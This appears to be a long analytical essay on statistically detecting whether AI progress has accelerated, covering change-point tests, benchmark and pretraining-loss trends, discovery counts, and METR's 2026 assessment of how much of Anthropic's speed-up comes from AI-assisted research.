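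Comparing each model only with the one before it wastes most of the evidence. Cao and colleagues point out that the difference between two readings has twice the variance of a single reading. Here that difference would have a standard error of 0.85 doublings, four times the change in pace it is meant to detect. METR (2026) similarly says, in a note on the limits of time horizons, that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A 20% lead is about a quarter of a doubling.

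### What lengthens or shortens the wait

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time and gives the number of readings needed for at least 80% power.

| Assumptions | Readings | Months | Growth by then, new pace and old |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 12 | 8-fold, 3.3-fold |
| Standard error of 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 4-fold, 2.2-fold |
| A reading every month | 9 | 9 | 4.8-fold, 2.4-fold |
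| Monthly readings with a standard error of 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 2.8-fold, 1.8-fold |
| Standard error of 0.93 | 8 | 16 | 16-fold, 4.9-fold |
| Date of the change unknown | 7 | 14 | 11-fold, 4-fold |
| Old trend estimated from 12 earlier readings | 11 | 22 | 45-fold, 8.8-fold |
| Both unknown date and estimated trend | 18 | 36 | 512-fold, 35-fold |

More precise measurements shorten the delay, but it shrinks only with the cube root of the variance. METR reports that its new task set in January 2026 reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By the same arithmetic, that cuts the wait from 16 months to 12. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a standard error of about 0.93 doublings, which brings the wait back to 16 months.

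More frequent measurements help only if their errors are independent. METR added models to its chart on fifteen dates between March 2025 and May 2026, about once a month, but some of those models were not among the most capable of their time. The models also attempted the same tasks. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, warned that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. Testing more models on those tasks would repeat the error.

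An observer who doesn't know the date of the change has to check every possible date after each reading, which gives noise more chances to look like a change. The table therefore uses a threshold of three standard errors for the rows with an unknown date. If the old trend is known, this threshold gives roughly one false alarm per 100 readings, or one every 17 years.

Detecting a speed-up takes longer when the old trend is uncertain. If observers have only two years of earlier readings, the wait rises from 12 months to 22, because they may have misjudged the old slope and part of what looks like a speed-up could be that mistake. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the one measure on which it found no speed-up.

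Climate scientists have much longer records and still disagree about whether global warming has accelerated. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) describes one study with data up to 2023 that found a recent surge was not yet detectable, and another with data up to 2024 that found acceleration with over 98% confidence. The studies disagreed partly because the second had newer data (2023 and 2024 were exceptionally warm) and partly because they used different tests.

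Vera-Valdés tested temperature data for acceleration in periods that all began in 1970 and ended in successive months from 1990 to 2025, and raised the threshold to allow for the 432 tests. With one type of curve, acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023 in one dataset, late 2023 in a second and mid-2024 in a third. It was still undetectable in the other two at the end of 2025, although a single test on all the data found it in all five. Because temperature fluctuations tend to persist from month to month, the threshold for that single test also had to rise, from 1.96 standard errors to between 2.5 and 2.6.

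### When growth feeds on itself

Self-accelerating growth is harder to detect early than a sudden change of pace because it begins at the old pace and departs from it gradually. In an extreme form, the growth rate of capability y rises with y itself, so that y becomes infinite at a finite date:

steady growth: y = e^(gt)

self-accelerating growth: y = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

Both start at y = 1 with growth rate g, and ε sets how strongly the growth rate responds to capability. If ε is 0.25, the growth rate doubles each time capability rises 16-fold, and y becomes infinite at t = 4/g. Real capability would reach a limit before then, so the formula can describe only the period before that limit.

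Halfway to the divergence, at t = 2/g, steady growth has reached e² = 7.4 and self-accelerating growth has reached (½)^(−4) = 16. The ratio is 2.2, a gap of 1.1 doublings, which is less than two standard errors of a single reading. The gap is the same whatever the value of g, because g cancels out. A quarter of the way to the divergence, the gap is only 0.2 doublings.

Combining readings works better than using only the last one. The next table uses the method from the first example, with a reading every two months, a standard error of 0.6 doublings, and the old trend and starting date known.

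| Doubling time at the start | Time to divergence | Time until 80% chance of detection | Share of the time already gone | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 81 months | 38 months | 47% | 43 months |
| 7 months | 40 months | 22 months | 54% | 18 months |
| 4 months | 23 months | 14 months | 61% | 9 months |
| 2 months | 12 months | 8 months | 69% | 4 months |

The faster the takeoff, the larger the share of it that passes before anyone can detect it. A fast takeoff departs from the old trend sooner but produces fewer readings. In the first example, doubling the speed-up would shorten the wait by only about a third. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate would take only months. If such a takeoff lasted six months, an observer who gets a reading every two months would have only three.

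Most of the growth in capability still lies ahead at the moment of detection, so a late warning still has some value. In the seven-month row, capability has grown about 23-fold by then, and the 18 months left are enough for measures prepared in advance. A law that takes two years to pass would be ready in time only in the slowest case. These figures are also optimistic because they assume a known starting date, which nobody would really have.

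Detecting a speed-up here means only that steady growth no longer fits the data, not that growth is self-accelerating. Over the first 22 months of the seven-month case, the self-accelerating curve stays within about 0.2 doublings of a path whose doubling time drops once, from seven months to four, in month ten. Even someone who knew both curves exactly would need about 30 months to tell them apart with 80% power, which leaves ten months.

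Vera-Valdés proves that, given enough data, a test for a break will find one in a smoothly accelerating trend. Finding a break therefore doesn't show that anything sudden happened, and the date the test returns may not correspond to any event.

### Tests built for asset bubbles

Economists have developed tests for growth that feeds on itself, mostly to find bubbles in asset prices. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes a simple version, leaving aside terms for recent changes:

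change in y = α + β × previous y + noise

If β is above zero, y rises faster the higher it already is. When capability is measured on a logarithmic index, this is close to the law for self-accelerating growth, in which the rate is k × C. But a time horizon measured in hours also grows in proportion to its level when it doubles at a constant pace, so even steady growth would count as explosive under this test.

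The usual version of the test, called GSADF, runs this regression on every stretch of the data above a minimum length and keeps the most explosive result (*Testing for explosive bubbles*, 2022). It needs enough readings to fill many such stretches, and stricter thresholds because it searches so many. Analysts also ignore brief spikes. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019), on the European carbon market, requires the result to stay above its threshold for at least log T readings in a row, where T is the total number of readings. That came to seven weeks for the carbon prices. With 24 AI readings, one every two months, it would be four readings, or eight months. The same paper warns that the test often finds explosive growth where there is none if errors persist from one reading to the next.

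Daily or weekly prices meet these requirements better than AI benchmarks do. Researchers could run the test on AI companies' share prices instead, but *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cautions that explosive prices can reflect explosive fundamentals. A positive result could therefore mean either that AI was accelerating or that investors were overexcited.

### What prior beliefs can add

An observer who already thinks a change is likely needs less evidence to act. Albert Shiryaev's version of change detection starts with a probability that the change will happen before each reading, and updates it with each likelihood ratio. It raises the alarm when the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold. If the starting probabilities are right, this method gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

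In the self-accelerating case, though, analysts' conclusions during the first third of the takeoff depend mainly on what they believed at the start. In the seven-month row, for example, one analyst might initially give self-acceleration a 2% chance and another 30%. After 14 months the readings typically favour self-acceleration over steady growth by a factor of only 1.7, which moves the first analyst to 3% and the second to 42%. After 20 months the factor is about 39, and they are at 44% and 94%.

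METR's note on time horizons gives an example of how much such beliefs matter. The AI Futures timelines model forecasts when AI will automate coding. One of its parameters sets how much more or less effort each doubling of the time horizon takes than the one before. METR notes that there is little data on this parameter, yet varying it moves the predicted date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

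Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, revised a forecast well before a formal test would have justified it. In January 2026, Cotra was unsure whether the pace had changed and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. If the time horizon had grown at the long-run pace from Opus 4.5's five hours, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by then, which was inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. That single estimate was therefore not enough to reject the old trend, but it could reasonably shift the view of someone who already suspected a speed-up.

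### Several indicators and early ones

Combining indicators reduces noise. In Cao and colleagues' formula, four independent and equally good indicators are equivalent to one with half the standard error, which would shorten the wait in the first example from 12 months to 8. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent indicators, and the wait would be 10 months. AI indicators are probably correlated, since they often test the same models on similar tasks.

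An average can also hide a change that affects only some of its parts. According to *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026), acceleration may already be detectable in some regions but not yet in the global average, which also includes regions where it is weak or delayed. Likewise, an acceleration that began in programming might appear late in an index of many skills. Testing each indicator separately avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent indicators, each tested once at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

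As a compromise, Cao and colleagues' method assumes that a change affects only some of the indicators, and gives little weight to those that show no sign of it. It also assumes that the affected indicators all change at the same time, but revenue and benchmark scores may respond to the same advance months apart.

Unreleased models and the amount of research that AI does inside a company might serve as leading indicators, which change before capability does. An equally precise indicator that changes three months earlier would show a speed-up three months sooner, which is a large gain when only nine months are left. But early signals are often ambiguous, as METR found with Anthropic's internal evidence.

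A leading indicator can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose one would move in 80% of self-accelerating takeoffs and in 40% of cases with steady growth. Seeing it move would double the odds of self-acceleration, raising the estimate of the analyst who began at 30% to 46%. That is a larger change than 14 months of capability readings would typically produce. However, the 80% and 40% figures are hard to estimate because nobody has yet observed a takeoff.

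## Testing capability and discovery data for a change of pace

Analysts have tested three kinds of AI data for a change of pace: benchmark scores, companies' records of how well their models predict text, and counts of discoveries. Benchmark scores began rising faster in 2024. OpenAI's text-prediction record changes pace much more sharply, but not until 2026, so the two changes probably reflect different events.

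### Eight curves and four measures

The fullest test of benchmark scores is a study Epoch AI published in April 2026. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from a coding test called WeirdML. In the table, y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
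|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if the data justify it | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
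| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to progress so far |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Epoch AI allowed most of the other curves to bend only upwards, which made a gradual slowdown hard to detect.

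A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors in predicting later models' scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window validation. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, so it could not pick a period that favoured a particular answer.

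More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that draws a smooth path between record-setting models and scores the curves day by day. Its main conclusions were the same each time.

Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than non-reasoning models and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the only measure without a speed-up, a single straight line predicted best.

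Epoch AI then checked how secure each winning curve's lead was by leaving out one model, or a tenth of the daily data, at a time. On each of the three measures that sped up, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the winner, some implying a constant new pace and others a pace that keeps rising. The ECI forecasts cover less than two years, enough for only three separate six-month periods, and curves that agree on the present level and pace hardly diverge in six months.

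The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have fitted it in mid-2024, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. The split's success does not show what caused the speed-up either, because several changes came close together. Epoch AI notes that within a few months companies began to use more reinforcement learning, use more computing power for each answer and have models write out their reasoning.

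The three measures cover many of the same models and all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so they are not three independent confirmations. If each had a 10% chance of showing a speed-up by fluke, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1% if they were independent, but close to 10% if the same few unusual models drove them all.

### Telling a jump from a change of slope

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024 and that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. The April date is five months before o1-preview was released. Progress may have sped up before reasoning models appeared, but a jump in the data can also shift the estimated date.

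Suppose an index gains 10 points a year, jumps by 5 points one day and then resumes its earlier pace. An analyst who draws a line from just before the jump to a year later gets 15 points a year and reports a 50% speed-up. After two years the line gives 12.5 points a year, and after five years 11. The apparent speed-up fades as data accumulate, whereas a real change of slope would not. The analyst can avoid this error by leaving out the period of the jump and comparing the slopes before and after it.

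Epoch AI's scores for leading models, as they stood at the end of 2025, allow a rough version of that comparison.

| Period | From and to | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 – May 2024 | GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| May 2024 – December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro to o1 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| December 2024 – November 2025 | o1 to Gemini 3 Pro | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The pace after the middle period is about twice the pace before it, so the slope probably changed. There may also have been a jump, because the middle seven months added 10 points, and the later pace would have added only about 7. But the extra 3 points are about as large as the margin of error on a single score, and GPT-3.5's score is much less certain than that.

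A jump can also shift the estimated date of a change. The outer two lines, if extended towards each other, meet in December 2023, nine months before o1-preview. An analyst who fits two lines that have to join will therefore tend to place the bend too early, which may be why a change in late 2024 looked like one in April.

The industry's best score can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Two successive doublings of the industry's pace would have meant progress at four times the original rate, which has not happened.

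Epoch AI's scores support the first half of this account. OpenAI's models gained about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in May 2024, then 15 a year up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Anthropic's gained about 11 a year from Claude 2 in 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then 14 a year up to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The scores stop too early to test the later break.

Allowing for a jump also affects estimates from Anthropic's own index. METR estimates a speed-up of about 1.9 times, assuming no jump, while dprkay's alternative includes a jump at Mythos and needs a slope only 1.63 times the earlier one.

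Another mistake is to choose the date of a break after looking at the data and then test it as if it had been fixed in advance. This ignores that searching over many dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a break. The 40% speed-up in time horizons is more vulnerable to this problem than the 90% speed-up in ECI. The time-horizon speed-up may also be partly due to the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

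### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text, and later stages, including reinforcement learning, teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The base model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is:

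log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as part of a proposal for shared safety limits. The next table gives figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the typical probability each one implies.

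| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*The typical probability is a geometric mean.*

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the loss data. The data cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, but they left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old pace.

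The bend is too large to result only from searching for the best date, but its estimated size depends on how the trend is fitted. With other fitting methods, the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

The ratio depends even more on the period before the bend, when progress was uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss then hardly changed for almost three years. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4. The average of 0.022 a year therefore combines a fast year with a long stall, and the new pace is only about twice that of the fast year.

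Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 from the following year. OpenAI was therefore able to achieve part of the recent improvement a year before the bend by training a bigger model.

### Four explanations for one bend

The dramatic explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research behind pretraining. The bend came as companies were using AI for more of their research, and METR tentatively credits AI with most of the speed-up it found at Anthropic. If this explanation is right, loss should keep falling quickly even when training runs stop growing.

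A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI recovered from a stall. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing capacity kept growing. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a base model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved the pretraining problems, it could use the accumulated ideas and spare computing power in a few quick steps. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2, which is long enough for a large training run of three or four months. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but the explanation fits both the long flat stretch and the date of the bend. If it is right, the fall should slow once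 OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Larger training runs could also explain much of the fall without any improvement in research. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of time. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI simply trained bigger models. If they lie below it, OpenAI found better methods, though the chart could not show whether people or AI found them.

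Finally, the bend could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model has a total loss of 91 on a passage of 100 tokens, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 90 longer tokens, a model with a total loss 10% lower, at 81.9, also scores 0.91 per token. Such a change could hide progress in 2024, making the stall look worse than it was. It could not create a bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

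The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the test text is to blame, because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train on more of it. Ivanov checked a related point in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models whose base models are public. Results on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to Ivanov's main finding. This weakens Ord's objection, but OpenAI's mix of training data may have changed more than that of the public models. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small.

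| Explanation | What should happen next | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Loss keeps falling fast for a given amount of training compute | Compute for each model, and records of who or what found each improvement |
| Recovery from a stall | The fall slows after a few models | Dates when researchers found the improvements, and other companies' loss curves |
| Larger training runs | Loss follows the growth of training compute | Compute for each model |
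| Artefact | The bend shrinks on other tests | Loss per character on several kinds of recent text |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A company with new computing capacity, two years of unused ideas and capable research agents would get some benefit from each.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in capability

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than in earlier years, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so analysts can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

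The comparison supports the view that much of OpenAI's sevenfold speed-up was recovery from a stall, since Anthropic had no such stall and its loss sped up less. Problems peculiar to OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss sped up at all, so that smaller change is better evidence about the pace of research across the industry, though larger training runs could also have produced it.

If better prediction makes models more capable, benchmark scores should also have started rising faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. Ivanov's results can be used to estimate how large the break should have been. Among public models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best public reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year, so falling loss may account for the other 6.4.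 If that part became seven times as fast, ECI would gain about 52 points a year, four times the previous rate. The effect should be smaller for OpenAI, because so little of its earlier gains came from falling loss, but the lack of any break still needs explaining.

Three METR researchers offer a possible reason in a preliminary note that Techkoll describes. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while benchmarks let models use thousands of tokens per problem. Models also differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and OpenAI's may have improved at this and at prediction at different times. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

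So a flat loss curve in 2024 and 2025 did not mean that AI had stopped improving, and a steep one in 2026 does not mean that overall capability is growing seven times as fast. Loss is still a fairly clean measure of one input to capability, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning aimed at familiar benchmarks.

### Counting discoveries

Discoveries are a more direct sign of what AI can do outside a test. METR's August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, collected public records in software security, mathematics and algorithm design. It marked January 2026 as a possible turning point in all of them, which avoids searching each series for the date that makes the acceleration look largest. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

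The sharpest change was in reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, up to | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
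| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

By early August, the US national database had also recorded as many vulnerabilities as in all of 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because it includes reports on individual products like these. The counts may also share a cause, Anthropic's offer in April of up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

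More vulnerability reports don't necessarily mean a proportionate rise in danger. According to the security company VulnCheck, the total number of vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a report, so the number used may still catch up.

In mathematics, METR found a likely but less measurable acceleration. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics preprints in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Progress on lists of open problems is a better measure, but solutions are rare. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 open problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In 2026, up to August, people and AI settled two more and half of another. Even if that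 counts as three, the old rate would produce three or more in that time by chance about one time in nine.

The problems posed by Paul Erdős give a larger sample, and the number of solutions credited to AI has risen sharply in 2026. But METR had to infer solution dates from papers' publication years, and its series also sped up in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain.

The evidence from mathematics has become somewhat stronger since August, when METR considered the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which date from 2000, too sparse to be informative because mathematicians had solved only one. An OpenAI model has since solved at least one more, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to gw. At the old rate of one solution in 26 years, the chance of at least one in the eleven months since January 2026 would be about 3.5%. At three times that rate, it would be about 10%.

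Together, these results suggest that mathematics has sped up, but they can't show whether the faster pace will last. When a model becomes able to solve a new class of problems, it has decades of unsolved ones to work through, so solutions arrive in a burst even if AI ability rose only once. The burst will fade if the remaining problems are too hard, and continue if new models keep becoming able to solve harder ones. The same is true of vulnerabilities, since old software contains flaws that have gone undiscovered for years.

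METR found no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms, the kind of discovery closest to AI research. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, AI has contributed five improvements, but they make up a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not increased. The best proven bound on the speed of matrix multiplication has barely moved since 2010. METR finds the lack of clear acceleration puzzling, because in January 2026 a research team reported that a simple AI method had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried.

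METR suggests several reasons why some fields have sped up more than others:

- People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on other problems.
- Some problems may suit language models better, or companies may have trained their models harder on them.
- Some fields may have better records, since poor records tend to hide an acceleration.
- Companies may keep their discoveries secret.

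Secrecy matters most in algorithm design, where an AI company gains more from using a better training method than from publishing it. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Fable 5 helps with some kinds of frontier AI development. Progress could therefore accelerate inside the companies without the acceleration appearing in the public record.

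## Finding out whether AI is the cause of a speed-up

A company can speed up because it buys more computing power, hires more researchers, finds a better training method, catches up with a rival, or uses AI to do research. The cause affects how long the faster pace will last. Hiring stops helping when the company stops expanding, whereas an AI that speeds up research may help build a better AI that speeds up research further. Benchmark scores alone can't separate these causes, because a point gained through hiring looks the same as one gained through AI.

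### Dividing the credit

Economists use growth accounting to explain why an economy grew. They weight the growth of each input by its share of total costs:

growth in output = labour's share × growth in labour + capital's share × growth in capital + remainder

The remainder is the growth that the measured inputs don't explain. Economists usually attribute it to better technology, but it also contains every error in the other figures.

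Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly divides the sources of AI progress into training compute and "compute multipliers", improvements in method that get the same result with less compute. Researchers find these improvements using their own labour and compute for experiments. Such accounts don't list AI assistance separately. Unless a company measures it directly, its effect is part of the remainder, along with new training methods and errors in the capability index.

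If analysts attribute to AI whatever part of a speed-up they can't otherwise explain, a small error in measuring the total can become a large error in AI's share. Suppose an index used to gain 15 points a year, and analysts know that hiring and a new training method have added 5 points a year. They would then attribute any gain above 20 points a year to AI.

| Estimated speed-up | Extra points a year | Known causes | Left for AI | AI's share |
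|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 6 | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| 1.9 times | 13.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 63% |
| 2.8 times | 27 | 5 | 22 | 81% |

AI's share of a speed-up also depends on how analysts divide it between causes whose effects multiply. Kwa considers a company whose computing power grows eightfold while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. On Kwa's assumptions, the computing power makes research 2.55 times as fast and AI makes it twice as fast, for a combined 5.1 times. If analysts count AI first, it raises the pace from 1 to 2, which is 24% of the total increase. If they count it last, it raises the pace from 2.55 to 5.1, which is 62%. Comparing the logarithms of the two effects, as growth accounting does, gives AI 43% in either order.

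Some causes of a speed-up are temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of companies' spending on computing power. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises from 1% to 50%, the compute used for it grows fiftyfold even when the total stays the same, but after that its share can at most double.

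A total can also accelerate even if none of its parts does. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew. An index of the industry's best models can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

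### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, drew on internal figures that outsiders rarely see. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

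Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list its shares. METR relies on donations and took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

METR used Anthropic's capability index, AECI, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The table also includes two alternative fits by dprkay, the reader who redrew METR's chart.

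| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| dprkay: a jump at Mythos and a new slope from then on | 1.63 times |
| dprkay: a jump at Mythos and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

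At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brings roughly as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval seems to rule out a very small speed-up, but only if the chosen analysis is right.

METR gives two possible reasons why its figure is lower when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the speed-up since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide. Comparing companies can't isolate AI's effect, because they all use AI in their research.

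dprkay proposed the ten-week delay because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and to train the next one with its help. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. When dprkay looked only at Opus models, which are smaller than Mythos, they were gaining almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The Opus models would soon overtake Mythos at that rate, so part of their gain is probably catching up, perhaps because Anthropic trains them on Mythos's outputs. With so few models, the data can't settle which fit is best.

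### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the total speed-up is only 1.4 times, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.3 times the old one.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the main rival explanations, did not cause the acceleration, but other explanations remain. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes pointed to hiring. One thought it mattered most, and the other put it in the top two. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a "non-AI factor".

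METR also thinks that non-AI factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and the timing supports this. Anthropic's staff were merging 2.5 times as much code per person as before AI in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the next quarter, and 8 times as much in the one after. A model's score reflects research from months before its release, so AI assistance was probably too weak to have caused most of the first gains. Anthropic traced an early part of the speed-up to advances that people had made without meaningful help from the models of the time.

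METR therefore claims that AI is probably sustaining the faster pace, whatever started it. This requires the earlier causes to have faded while AI's contribution grew. That is plausible, since a new training method gives a limited boost. But the AECI scores can't show it, because they would stay on the same straight line if the cause changed and the pace didn't.

Most of the evidence that could show whether AI is the cause of a speed-up is secret. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not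 discuss.

How much weight the 80% deserves then depends on how much we trust METR. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its finding at least did not confirm what it already believed. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment judged the speed-up to be about twofold. Even with full access to the evidence, they would probably still disagree about the cause.

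### What researchers say about their own productivity

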